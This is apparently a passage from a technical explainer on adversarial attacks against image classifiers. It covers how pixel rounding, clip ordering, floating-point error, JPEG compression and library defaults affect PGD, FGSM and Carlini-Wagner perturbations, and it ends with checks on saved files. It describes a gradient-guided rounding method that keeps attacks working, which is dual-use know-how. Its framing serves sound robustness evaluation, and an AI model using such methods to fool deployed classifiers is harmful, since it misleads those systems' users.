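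Standard L-infinity attacks often need little rounding. If PGD starts at the clean image and both the step and the budget are whole numbers of levels, every value is already whole, apart from tiny arithmetic errors. After a random start, only the values between the two limits are fractional. In the seven-step experiment of Yang and colleagues, 87% of values were at the budget limit when PGD finished, so rounding could affect at most the other 13%.

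Rounding after every step can stop an attack from working. Foolbox's documentation gives a default step for L-infinity PGD of one thirtieth of the budget, or about 0.27 levels for a budget of 8/255. If a program rounded the image after each step of that size, every value that started on a whole level would return to it, and the attack would never change the clean image.

### What rounding did to published attacks

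Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from 2019 conferences and found only three that clearly worked with whole brightness levels. They remark that a defence could block most of the other attacks just by checking whether every pixel value in its input is a whole level.

They first calculated how rounding changes the size of a perturbation. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so rounding cancels the perturbation completely if that amount is below half a level. If it is between half a level and one level, rounding increases every change to a full level. For perturbations in random directions, the effect depends on the root-mean-square change per value. For ImageNet photographs, rounding shrinks these perturbations on average when that change is below about 0.28 levels, and slightly enlarges them when it is above. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) had made the same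 kind of calculation.

They then used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to attack networks. Against an undefended ResNet-18, ordinary rounding ruined FGSM, its iterative version, an L2 version of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. These attacks searched for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify the image, and that change was often smaller than one pixel level.

Their remedy uses the gradient to choose between rounding up and rounding down. Let e be the whole-level change to a colour value and g the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to raise. In that notation, the method picks whichever of the two options has the smaller value of

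e² − λ·g·e.

The first term favours small changes and the second favours harmful ones. Suppose the attack proposes a change of 0.6, which can be rounded to 0 or 1. The objective is 0 for the first option and 1 − λg for the second, so the method rounds up only if λg is greater than 1. When λ is zero, it always chooses the smaller change. As λ grows, it rounds more values in the direction that the gradient favours. The method searches for the smallest λ that makes the image fool the network, and this search took at most 18 runs of the network per image.

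With this method, the attacks on ResNet-18 worked almost as well on images with whole-number pixel levels as they had without rounding. FGSM's success rate rose by 10 percentage points at a root-mean-square change of 0.4 levels, because the method computes a second gradient at the attacked image and can cancel changes that no longer help.

Rounding can also undo much larger perturbations. Bonnet and colleagues show four photographs that they attacked with L2 PGD and saved as PNG files. After ordinary rounding, none of the four fooled an undefended ResNet-50, and only one fooled an adversarially trained version, even though the changes made to attack the trained version averaged 7 to 12 levels. They chose these photographs as some of the worst cases for visible distortion, so the results are weak evidence of how often rounding usually undoes an attack. These attacks probably failed because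 the method had kept the smallest successful change, which left each image only just past the point where the label changes.

PGD with a fixed L-infinity budget keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, unless the program stops it at the first success. Its images should therefore usually be further past the point of first success, and rounding should undo fewer of them. Bonnet and colleagues did not test this case. Their method would suit it, since rounding a value up or down keeps it within the feasible interval when both ends are whole. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) extends the choice to more than two levels per value, which can take a value outside the interval. Under a budget of 8 with four options, a proposed change of 8 could become 6, 7, 8 or 9, so the program would have to exclude 9.

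Carlini and Wagner had already dealt with rounding in 2016. They ignored it during the search, then rounded the result and repaired any failure by changing one pixel value at a time. The repair always worked in their experiments, and they counted an attack as successful only after rounding.

As with other constraints, it can help to enforce whole pixel levels during the search, because later steps can compensate for the rounding. Bonnet and colleagues tried this with DDN, an L2 attack that adjusts its own budget. Ordinary rounding after every step gave the worst results. Their own rounding method worked better when applied at the end of the attack, and better still when applied after every step.

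The file format can also change the image after rounding. PNG stores whole levels exactly, but JPEG compresses small blocks of pixels and can change individual values by several levels. A JPEG copy of a permitted image may therefore exceed the budget, and it may no longer fool the model.

### How the libraries order their clips

In exact arithmetic, the order of the budget and range clips does not matter if the clean image is valid, as the 2016 double-clip formula showed. Programs can still produce small violations because computers store decimals with limited precision. The table shows what four libraries do after each sign step.

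| Library | Order of the clips | Range clip by default |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans (TensorFlow version) | range, budget, range | off |
| Torchattacks | budget, range | on, from 0 to 1 |
| Captum | budget, range | off |
| ARES | budget, range | on, from 0 to 1 |

CleverHans clips to the pixel range inside its single-step function, then subtracts the clean image, clips the difference to the budget and adds the clean image back. According to a comment in the code, the subtraction and addition can introduce a small numerical error, so the program clips to the range again. Without that last clip, a value that had been exactly 1 could end up slightly above 1.

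The same subtraction and addition can also push the change slightly over the budget, and a final range clip does not correct this. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the gap between neighbouring values just below 1 is about 0.00000006, or 0.000015 brightness levels. An error this small almost never affects a prediction, but it can make an image fail a strict test that the change is at most ε, or combine with truncation to lower a pixel by a whole level. CleverHans allows a tolerance of 0.000001 in one check, which compares the budget with the width of the valid range. A code comment explains that with a budget of 0.2 and a range from 0.5 to 0.7, the computed width can fall just short of 0.2.

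Precomputing the lower and upper limits avoids most of these errors, because the program never subtracts the clean image and adds it back. Lower precision makes the errors larger. Fox and colleagues loaded their models with 16-bit numbers, which just below 1 are spaced about an eighth of a brightness level apart. It is safer to keep the attacked image in 32-bit numbers and convert only the copy that goes into the network.

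A missing range clip matters far more than these errors. CleverHans and Captum, a PyTorch library, apply one only if the user supplies the limits. Without the clip, an attack can lower a black pixel from 0 to −8. If the saving program clips that value to 0, it removes the change. If the program converts it directly to an unsigned 8-bit number, the value can wrap round to 248, which turns black into almost white.

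SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* lists the pixel range and the perturbation budget as separate constraints, with a default range of 0 to 1. By default, though, the library passes the attack to Foolbox. Foolbox's default is a random start, which SecML-Torch turns off by default. The same Foolbox attack can therefore give different results depending on whether the user calls it directly or through SecML-Torch.

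By default, Foolbox takes 40 steps with the same ratio of step size to budget as the 2017 MNIST attack, so it also cannot move a pixel from one end of a full-width interval to the other.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has a projection function that covers several norms. eliegoudout, in *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, a proposed change to the toolbox, added a keyword that labels the default projection "suboptimal" and noted that the attack classes could not select the optimal version already in the code. The choice makes no difference under an L-infinity budget, because clipping gives the exact projection. Under the other norms, a user can't assume that a library's projection function returns the nearest permitted point.

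### Checks on the saved file

Reading the file back and testing it catches most of these errors, whatever caused them:

1. Save the image in a lossless format such as PNG, then load it again. Run the remaining checks on the loaded copy.
2. Confirm that it has the same width, height and colour channels as the original file.
3. Subtract the original using signed whole numbers, because unsigned 8-bit subtraction can turn −3 into 253. The largest difference must not exceed the budget, rounded down to whole levels.
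4. Run the model on the file with its normal resizing and normalisation, and count only the attacks that still succeed.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with a budget of zero. The files should match the originals exactly, and accuracy should equal clean accuracy.
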